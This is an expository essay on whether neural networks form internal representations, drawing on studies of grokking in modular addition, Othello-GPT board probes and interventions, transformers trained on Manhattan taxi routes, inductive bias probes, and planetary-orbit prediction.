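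Rothschild's distinction between training and its product answers the argument above, but his evidence about the product is mostly that it behaves more like someone reasoning than like a conditioned animal. A critic could reply that a vast store of patterns could produce the same behaviour. Rothschild himself notes that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of systems that obey them. Stronger evidence has to come from inside a network, and it is easiest to get when the task is simple enough that researchers know what a representation of it would look like.

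### A network that learned to add on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around to zero at a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock. If the modulus is 113, then 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, so an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables like this with a modulus of 97. (A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, in which components called attention heads carry information from one token to another.) Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input marked 4 as closer to 5 than to 60. One network learning division was almost perfect on the half of the table it was trained on within a thousand steps, but took nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half. Power and colleagues called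 such late generalisation grokking. It didn't happen for x³ + xy² + y, where the networks only memorised their examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

When each number is a separate symbol, the training examples most similar to an untrained sum are those that share one of its two numbers. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, which equals 1, these include 3 + 4 and 2 + 5. None of them has the answer 1, because changing one number always changes the sum. A learner that only recapitulated its training would copy the answers of these similar examples and get every untrained sum wrong, which is worse than guessing. So every untrained sum is a new input by the definition given earlier, even though its two numbers are familiar.

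Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network gets its answers. They trained a transformer with a single layer on 30% of the table for modulus 113, or about 3,830 sums. It soon answered all of these correctly, and began to get the rest right after about 10,000 passes through the data. By then it was adding by rotation. It turns each number a into an angle of 2πka/P, where P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. After combining the angles for a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score of roughly:

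score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

The sum runs over the frequencies the network uses. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of P, which happens only when c is the right answer.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, each step round the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 3 becomes 154.3° and 5 becomes 257.1°. Together they make 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the angle for 1. The network holds the sine and cosine of each angle, so it adds the angles by means of a trigonometric identity:

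cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
= (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

This is the cosine of 51.4°. A matching identity gives the sine, and the two together fix the angle. The scores for the seven possible answers, at three frequencies, are:

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
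| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer here, but with a modulus of 113, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. Adding other frequencies widens the gap between them, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. The network in the study used five.

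A formula that fits a network's behaviour might not be what the network computes, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. When they removed the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the hidden activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

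The rotations meet most of Gallistel's criterion. Adding two numbers corresponds to making one turn after another, just as an ant's walking two stretches of a journey corresponds to adding two pairs of coordinates in its brain. The network uses this correspondence to get its answers. But nothing outside the table causes the symbols, so it is unclear what they refer to. Power and colleagues point out that adding modulo 96 and multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 produce the same table except for the names of the symbols, so a network trained only on the symbols has no information about which operation it is performing.

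The network's training also bears on the claim that only errors matter. Nanda and colleagues divide it into three periods. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually switched to using rotations for the training sums, while its performance on the untrained sums hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the remaining memorised answers, and performance on the untrained sums rose sharply. The training loss was already low when the rotations began to form. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never generalised.

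*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, describes grokking as a competition between two circuits that differ in efficiency. The memorising circuit needs more weight for every additional sum, whereas the rotations need the same amount however many sums there are, so with enough data weight decay favours the rotations. In 2023, Varma and colleagues used this account to predict that a network that had already generalised would return to memorising if it was then trained on too few examples, and confirmed it. The same type of network, trained by the same algorithm, can therefore learn either a table or a rule, depending on how many examples it is trained on.

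It can also end up with a different rule. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes an earlier finding that some transformers add by the "Clock" method, which resembles reading a clock face, and others by a less familiar "Pizza" method. Both methods place the numbers on circles. Two networks can therefore produce the same answer for every entry in the table but compute it differently.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the change as a shift from rote memorisation to understanding a principle. This is partly right, but the principle covers only the addition table modulo 113. Each number had already appeared in about 68 training sums. The network has no symbol for 113 and no input that sets the modulus, and its angles are all multiples of a 113th of a turn. Someone who understands modular addition can also compute 3 + 5 modulo 11, but this network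 would need new training to do so.

### A board that never appears in the data

The board game Othello is suitable for testing Hornstein's argument because a list of moves leaves out the state of the board. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. They used an arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 squares that players can fill, and did not give the model the rules, the colours or the shape of the board.

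In their games, Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the move traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. The list of moves contains only "C5". White may reply at C4, C6 or E6. The reply at C6 is legal only because D5 has changed colour, so to predict it, a network must somehow take account of a change that the list does not include.

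Li and colleagues measured how often the network's first choice was illegal:

| Training data | Illegal first choices |
|---|---|
| 20 million games of random legal moves | 0.01% |
| 20 million random games, none opening at C5 | 0.02% |
| About 112,000 championship games | 5.17% |
| None | 93.29% |

Black has four opening moves, so leaving out C5 removes a quarter of all possible games. Memorised transcripts cannot explain the low error rate in those games. Some of the boards may still have appeared in training, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

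Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board in the network by training a probe, a small model that predicts the state of each square from the network's activations. A linear probe, which takes weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of the squares. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% at best. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe misclassified 25% or more.

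Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network had recorded the board from the point of view of the player about to move. When they used a linear probe to classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to that player) or "yours", it was right about up to 99.6% of the squares. The earlier linear probe had failed because it was used to classify discs as black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and white in the other two cases, so no single weighted sum can separate the colours on that basis.

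### What an intervention adds to a probe

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to recover the board. The list of moves already determines the board, so any activations that preserve the moves contain that information, and a powerful enough probe could compute the board from them. Even when the network had random weights, the probe did much better than calling every square empty, which is wrong about 47% of the time. Comparing the trained network with a random one makes it less likely that the probe is computing the board entirely by itself. But the comparison can't show that the network uses the information about the board, which Harding's conditions also require.

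An intervention tests whether the network uses its record of the board to predict moves. The experimenter changes the activations so that the probe reads a different board, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the predictions fit the new board. Suppose that after Black opens at C5, the experimenter changes the network's record of D5 from black back to white. On the altered board, C4 and E6 are still legal replies for White, C6 no longer is, and B5, D3 and F5 have become legal. If the network uses the record, it should drop C6 and add only the three newly legal moves. Otherwise, the change should make no systematic difference to its predictions.

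No legal game could reach that altered position. Every opening move turns over a disc, so after one move Black always has four discs and White has one, but here Black has three and White two. Li and colleagues tested a thousand cases with unreachable boards and a thousand with boards that could occur in play. They used gradient descent to change the activations and left the weights alone. They had to repeat each change in several successive layers, because the next layer would otherwise restore part of the original board from the earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations for each change.

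The researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing:

| Change | Average errors after the change | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disc flipped, board reachable in play (Li) | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Disc flipped, board unreachable (Li) | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Disc flipped by simple addition (Nanda) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
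| Disc removed by simple addition (Nanda) | 0.02 | 2.73 |

Each wrong square counts twice, once as an illegal prediction and once as a missing legal one, so an average of 0.12 means about six wrong squares in a hundred cases. The artificial change alters several predictions at once in the way the rules require, so it seems unlikely to work by pushing the network into a state it never enters by itself and affecting the output by some unusual route.

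The interventions also meet Harding's condition that a representation can be wrong. After an intervention, the network's internal board no longer matches the game, and the mismatch explains which illegal move the network predicts, just as the displaced ant's error explains where it searches for its nest.

Othello-GPT is therefore a counterexample to the argument against networks. Researchers trained it only on moves paired with next moves, and it developed an internal state that corresponds to the board and guides its predictions. The result also counts against Hornstein's claim that matching patterns among observable things can't produce anything unobservable, at least where the observable data fully determine the unobservable thing. It is weaker evidence about causes and goals, which the data usually don't fully determine.

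### Many local rules

A network could, however, keep track of the board without learning the rules of Othello in any general form. In 2024, the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* described a mechanism in the network that, roughly, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is sometimes wrong, for example when B4 already belonged to the player, and later layers have to correct it.

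The network seems to predict legal moves in the same piecemeal way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and single units in the middle and later layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Othello-GPT appears to hold separate versions of the rule for different places on the board, whereas an ordinary program would apply one short rule to every square. The researchers thought it had most likely learned many independent rules, although they couldn't rule out a single compact procedure alongside them.

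Given this, the network could handle the unreachable boards without knowing the general rule that all legal moves follow. In the example above, B5 becomes legal because a black disc on C5 now lies between it and a white disc on D5, and rows like that occur in thousands of ordinary games. The altered position is new as a whole, but its parts are familiar. The network can combine those parts in ways it never met in training, which a table of positions could not do.

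Local rules do less to undermine the claim that the network represents the board, because whether a system has a representation doesn't depend on how it arrives at it. An ant that updated its estimate of its position through a hundred crude corrections would still have an estimate to steer by.

Readers of the interim report also pointed out that parallel computation may make any procedure look like a collection of local rules. A program that loops over every square performs a long series of local checks, and if those checks all ran at once, no loop would be visible. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, but working out the board one move at a time can take up to 60 steps, so many local rules applied in parallel might be about the best a network of this depth can do.

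Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network the local rules cover. For each unit, they fitted a small decision tree, which uses yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active the unit will be. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer well. To test the descriptions, they switched off the units that were supposed to respond to one pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 0.76% of cases.

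The effect was quite specific, but in most cases the network still gave the move some probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one that Maar found in 2025, a set of circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow rules of this kind. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that near the end of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. A method that needs less computation may work at that stage, since most of the empty squares are then legal moves. Yet changing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and something else.

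In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) examined how widely such representations occur. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and matched the models' internal features to the layout of the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work. The result makes it unlikely that the board representation is peculiar to one network or one probe. However, this accuracy is evidence that the activations contain information about the board, and the interventions remain better evidence that the networks use it.

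*MetaOthello* (2026) makes the task harder by varying the rules, so the same list of moves leads to different boards and a network has to take account of which rules apply. The paper's working definition of a world model is an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. This is weaker than what the interventions established, because a representation can be sufficient for reconstruction even if the network never uses it.

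The label "world model" has encouraged larger conclusions. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support the view that large language models build world models and, with qualifications, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board with a demonstrated role in its predictions, but argues that calling it a world model is not evidence of anything more. That seems right. The interventions show which board the network is using, but not how coherent its knowledge of the game is. However, the version trained on random games also does well on the stricter tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024).

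### Memory that a network can write to

Gallistel would still object that a network lacks a symbolic memory. The objection fits a network whose only memory is its weights, but many networks also keep information in their activations. In a recurrent network, some units receive their own previous activation as an input. The simplest case is a unit that adds each new input to what it already holds:

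new total = w × old total + input

If w is 1 and the inputs are the ant's eastward displacements of 30, 0 and −10 metres, the unit ends at 20, the same running total the ant keeps. Training has to bring w very close to 1 so that the total does not decay. After that, the unit can record a new journey without any change to the weights.

A transformer has no running total of this sort. It keeps the whole input in its context window and retrieves information from it through attention heads. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads in Othello-GPT attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's. A probe's accuracy at detecting whether a square was empty rose from 76.8% just before the first layer of attention heads to 98.9% just after it. The list of moves thus serves as a memory that the network reads selectively, and each new move adds an entry.

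A reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* explained a limitation of this memory. The network finishes working out the board after one move in a late layer, so the early layers that process the next move can't use the result. A human player keeps the board in view and changes a few discs each turn, but Othello-GPT has to work out the position again from the complete list of moves. A language model can avoid this limitation by writing an intermediate result as text, which then becomes part of the input for every layer.

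The objection is too strong as a claim about what networks can do while they process an input, but more convincing as a claim about what they retain. *Map Users and Mapmakers* notes that a system may reason productively with a model it has acquired and still lack a particular way to acquire another. A jay that buries a worm once can find it days later. After training ends, a transformer can use a fact that appears only once in its context window, but it loses the fact when that text leaves the window, unless someone has given it separate storage.

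## Testing whether a network that predicts well has learned the underlying structure

Othello-GPT almost always predicts a legal move, but that alone is weak evidence that it uses a record of the board, so researchers needed interventions to show that it does. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and four colleagues, shows why such accuracy is weak evidence, using a variant of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns rarely fill up before the end.

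A network that predicted exactly which next moves are legal after every possible sequence would have recovered the rules, at least in its outputs. The study proves this for any world with a finite number of states and fixed transitions between them. But a network whose predictions are very nearly right may still be far from recovering the rules, as the random program illustrates.

Two systems can also agree on every training input and still have learned different things. Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their paths, while Isaac Newton calculated their motion from the forces on them. Both methods give the same positions for one planet orbiting one star, so we can't tell which one a system uses even if it predicts those positions perfectly. A useful test has to change the task, for example by asking for the force itself or by having a second star pass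 close by.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The 2024 study changed the task by forcing detours. The researchers mapped Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and wrote each taxi ride as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers to predict the next direction, one on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million random walks between intersections.

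The researchers then set a fixed probability that, at each step, the taxi would have to take the legal turn the network ranked lowest. They always left a legal route to the destination.

| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% |
| Legal rides without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Legal rides, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 66% | 100% |
| Legal rides, 10% chance | 6% | 100% |
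| Legal rides, 50% chance | 0% | 93% |
| Legal rides, 75% chance | 0% | 51% |

Rides in the shortest-route data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 32% of such rides would contain at least one. The share of legal rides fell by 33 percentage points. This suggests that a single detour was enough to ruin nearly any ride, whereas a driver with a street map would have found another route.

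The study also introduced a score called sequence compression, which measures whether a network accepts the same continuations for two rides that have reached the same corner and have the same destination. A network with a perfect map scores 1. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. The researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's rides, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They also added random errors to correct rides at the network's error rate, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network lacked a good map, rather than having one and making occasional slips.

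*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked inside the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. The researchers could read off the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then changed the position recorded inside the network from one intersection to another. Both intersections were one move from the destination, but they required different moves. The network output the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the change and 8% when a random intersection was inserted instead.

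The network also held information about the streets. After an intersection was inserted and a move supplied, the record of the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%. By Harding's conditions, the network therefore represents its location and much of the street layout.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the network's failures to how it stores the intersections. It has to fit 4,516 of them into overlapping patterns of activation, and 90% of the variation among these patterns lies in only 244 dimensions. The overlap does little harm on ordinary rides, but the rides used to reconstruct the map started much farther from their destinations, a median of 32 moves away compared with a typical 9 in training. Late in such a ride, if the destination is still distant, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a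 different one can become stronger. The network then picks a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Its errors are thus concentrated in particular situations, which may explain why errors scattered at random did not reproduce the distorted map.

Many of these mistakes are harmless because the network represents intersections with the same legal exits by similar patterns. If it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal, and its record of the last few positions can then help it recover the correct location.

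Low sequence compression is also weaker evidence against a map than it seemed. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of rides that had reached the same corner. The network located both rides correctly in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of legal rides in the map test rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. These gains support their explanation, but compression remained well below 1, and the researchers had to supply the correct position.

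They found little evidence that the shortest-route network had learned the street map. They could reliably read the current intersection from that network for only 12.7% of intersections. A network trained on slightly varied shortest routes reached only 17.1%, although it was as large as the random-walk network. Shortest routes show little of what happens after a wrong turn, which probably explains the difference, though the random-walk network also trained on more routes. Othello networks showed the same pattern. In the 2024 study, a network trained on random games coped with forced moves almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

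Training also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one. Their ordinary transformer completed 85% of its rides legally when random legal turns replaced its own 75% of the time, compared with 74% in the original study. They also trained a version to predict both the next move and, given that move, its own next internal state. That version completed 95% of its rides legally, and its compression was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several moves at once also improves compression, but Teoh and colleagues found no such gain.

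### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that changes the kind of answer a network has to give, whereas a detour changes only the route. The test, called an inductive bias probe, measures how a trained network generalizes from a few examples of a new task to inputs whose labels it has not seen. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read the network's activations.

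A world model here consists of a set of states and a rule, φ, that assigns a state to each input. In Othello, the inputs are lists of moves, the states are boards, and φ maps each list to the board those moves produce. This is narrower than the usual notion of a world model because it doesn't directly specify how one state leads to another. A new task fits the world model if its answer depends only on the state. The experimenters create such a task by randomly labelling each state 0 or 1. They then fine-tune the trained network, meaning they train it further, on some inputs with their states' labels, and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many small datasets, starting each time from a fresh copy of the trained network.

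They don't score the predictions as right or wrong, because a state that is missing from the examples could have either label. They ask instead which inputs get the same prediction. If m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for input x, the two scores are:

R-IB = share of cases with m(x) = m(x′), when φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − share of cases with m(x) = m(x′), when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it treats inputs in different states differently. Both are averages over pairs of inputs and over datasets.

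Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can step right (R), step left (L) or stay (S). The inputs R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR and RRS both end at position 3. The two positions can receive the labels 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1, all equally likely. A learner sees the labels of R and RR and then makes a prediction for all four inputs. The table gives the predictions of three learners when position 2 has the label 0 and position 3 has the label 1, with their scores over all four labellings:

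| Learner | R | RRL | RR | RRS | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compares the opening steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner that compares opening steps gives RRL the same label as RR because both begin with two steps to the right. It labels sequences by their similarity to its examples, using a measure of similarity that ignores where the walker ends up. The constant predictor gets a perfect R-IB without learning anything, so R-IB is meaningless without D-IB. The learner that tracks the position scores only 0.5 on D-IB because the two positions share a label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their reported scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. The constant predictor still scores 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB after this rescaling.

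The probe thus estimates which inputs the learner treats as similar, something theorists of animal learning usually have to assume. If a network groups inputs by state when it learns something new, its measure of similarity already includes the structure of the domain.

### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to networks trained to predict a walker's next step and to networks trained to predict Othello moves. They used 100 datasets of 100 examples for each. The walker's networks always predicted a legal step when the line had five positions, and the Othello networks predicted a legal move more than 99% of the time. The table compares some of them with untrained networks, which began the new tasks with random weights:

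| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

LSTM and Mamba-2 networks carry a running state from one step to the next, which seems to suit the task of tracking a position. All the networks did well on lines with very few positions and worse as the number grew, and transformers consistently did worst.

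Training on Othello left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, so it became more likely to treat different boards alike. Vafa and colleagues suspected that it was treating boards with the same legal moves as the same board. Its D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five types of network had a lower D-IB for pairs with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, and when it got the board wrong, the board it produced often still had the correct set of legal moves.

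An Othello network's tendency to merge boards with the same legal moves resembles the way the taxi network stores intersections with the same exits close together. The taxi network did this and still had a good map, so the tendency doesn't show that an Othello network lacks a record of the board. A network could use such a record to choose moves, as Othello-GPT does, and still rely on something simpler when it has to learn a new task from 100 examples.

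The random labels also make D-IB a rather harsh test. They give the learner no reason to expect the same label for two boards that differ by a single disc, but in almost any task a person would care about, such as judging who is ahead, those boards would probably have the same answer. A network that sensibly guessed the same label for both would score lower on D-IB. R-IB doesn't have this problem, since two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label in any task about the board.

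To see whether the scores matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on three more natural tasks: whether black or white has more discs, whether black has more in the top or bottom half of the board, and whether black has more along the edges. The transformer's accuracy was:

| Task | Untrained | Trained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| More black or white discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
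| Top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Earlier training on moves helped all five types of network on all three tasks, so the networks had learned something useful about the board, regardless of what the probe indicates about how they learn random labels.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with better probe scores transfer better to the new tasks. They base this on the correlation between accuracy and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which should be higher for a better network. But they report only the absolute value of each correlation. For the edge task they give 0.96, while their published scores for the ten networks yield −0.96, which means that a higher ratio went with worse transfer. Much of this is due to an untrained recurrent network with a ratio of about 23, and without it the correlation is about −0.43. For the disc-counting task, the correlation across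 all ten networks is about −0.48. These results don't support the conclusion that networks with better probe scores transfer better.

### Planets and forces

In the best-known experiment from the same study, Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. The training data contained 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

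In Newton's theory, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these quantities are continuous, two inputs are rarely in exactly the same state, so the researchers used a more general form of the probe. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the state. They then compared its predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The oracle gave similar answers for similar states. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

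They also asked the network for the force itself. Newton's law gives its size as:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a given planet and star, only r changes. If the force is 1 at a distance of 1, it must be 0.25 at a distance of 2, so a learner that knew the law and could track the distance would need only one example per orbit. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted both the size and direction of the remaining forces poorly.

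Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a search program to find a formula that fitted the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five formulas, none of which was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

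A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could have learned the planets' masses from the original training, even one that had learned the law of gravity. The researchers allowed for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit, which left only the distance to work out. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a wrong formula.

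The five formulas are weaker evidence that the network has five laws of gravity. If its force predictions don't follow any short formula, the search for a formula may settle on a different bad fit for each sample. The network's inaccurate force predictions are still enough to show that it can predict orbits very accurately without being able to generalize from a few examples of force as Newton's law requires.

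### A reply: three changes to the network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came from the way the original network received and processed its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but nothing in an untrained network marks them as close. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from a weighted sum of the numbers that the trained network had learned for its token. The best weighted sum had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Points on a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, and they argue that a network with such a distorted map of space could hardly compute a distance, let alone a force.

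This doesn't prove that the network had no better map. It predicted positions very accurately, so it must have had some information about which bins were neighbours, perhaps in a form that a weighted sum could not recover. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that possibility. They also show how strongly the map depends on the number of bins. In a simpler task with one coordinate, they found:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

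V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Ten times as much data reduces the shortfall by a factor of about 14, but a tenth as many bins reduces it by a factor of about 21. But very wide bins make the predictions coarse, so the researchers also tried feeding the coordinates to the network as ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues had tried using ordinary numbers instead of tokens for the positions and found that it worked worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate as the network generates an orbit. The network uses each predicted position as input for the next, so small mistakes can grow until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies off. If each step made the error 10% larger, it would grow more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. To counter this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network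 learned to continue from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every size of training set.

Even then, when the network received up to 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the force in Newton's account less accurately than the shape of the orbit. The R² was about 0.998 for the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse and only about 0.9 for the force. When Liu and colleagues limited the input to the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Intermediate input lengths gave intermediate results.

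The last two positions matter because Newton's law allows one to approximate the next position from them:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. In a circular orbit with a radius of 1, a time step of 0.2 and units in which the acceleration at that distance is 1, a planet now at (1, 0) was previously at (0.980, −0.199). Doubling the current position and subtracting the previous one gives (1.020, 0.199), which is where the planet would go if nothing pulled on it. The star's pull adds (−0.04, 0), which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimals. The network can easily compute everything in the formula except the force, so training puts strong pressure on a network limited to two positions to compute the force as well.

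### What the reply establishes

Liu and colleagues' reply used data that made the task easier than in the original study. They used one planet and one time step, and gave every star the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the original study, the stars' masses varied tenfold. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity, but not how hard a star of unknown mass pulls on it. Estimating the pull takes at least a third position, so a network restricted to two could not have predicted the original study's orbits accurately. The same restriction would therefore probably not have fixed the original network.

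The tests also differ. Linear probes show that a network's activations contain the force in a simple form, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to report the force from a few examples. The short-context network might well pass that test, but Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on it.

Still, the reply makes it hard to blame the original failure on prediction training itself. Liu and colleagues also trained their networks only to predict the next position, and what the networks learned to represent depended on how the coordinates were encoded and how much of the past the networks received as input. The taxi experiments similarly showed that whether a network learns a map can depend on which rides it is trained on.

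How much this counts in favour of learning depends on where the changes came from. Treating space as continuous and training on noisy inputs are fairly general measures. Limiting the context to two positions is more specific, because Liu and colleagues chose that number knowing that in Newton's mechanics the next position depends on the last two. A researcher studying an unknown law would not know the right number. They could try several and keep the best predictor, but here they would have chosen the wrong network, since a longer context gave more accurate long-range predictions.

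The incubator bees' inherited function for the sun's course was also a well-chosen starting point, but it came from natural selection, whereas the network's restriction came from people who already knew Newton's laws. Teoh and colleagues offer a more general alternative, which is to train a network to predict its own next internal state. This requires no knowledge of Manhattan's streets, yet it improved the taxi network.

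### Whether a Keplerian model is a representation

Liu and colleagues describe the long-context network as a curve-fitter that is "effectively memorizing the training distribution". This seems too harsh, because the network has to work out the ellipse for each new planet, which a table of stored orbits would not do. The ant similarly has to work out its position afresh on each trip.

The ellipse's dimensions and orientation correspond to real features of the planet's path, so they meet the part of Gallistel's criterion that concerns sameness of form. They also satisfy the working definition of a world model in *MetaOthello*, which requires only enough information to reconstruct the hidden state, not an explicit model of how states change. Because every star in these data has the same mass, the ellipse and the planet's current position are enough to calculate the force on the planet and its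 velocity, except for which way it travels around the ellipse. The network has not yet been shown to use the ellipse. An experimenter could test this by altering the dimensions recorded in the network and checking whether the predicted path changed to match, as researchers did with the board in Othello-GPT.

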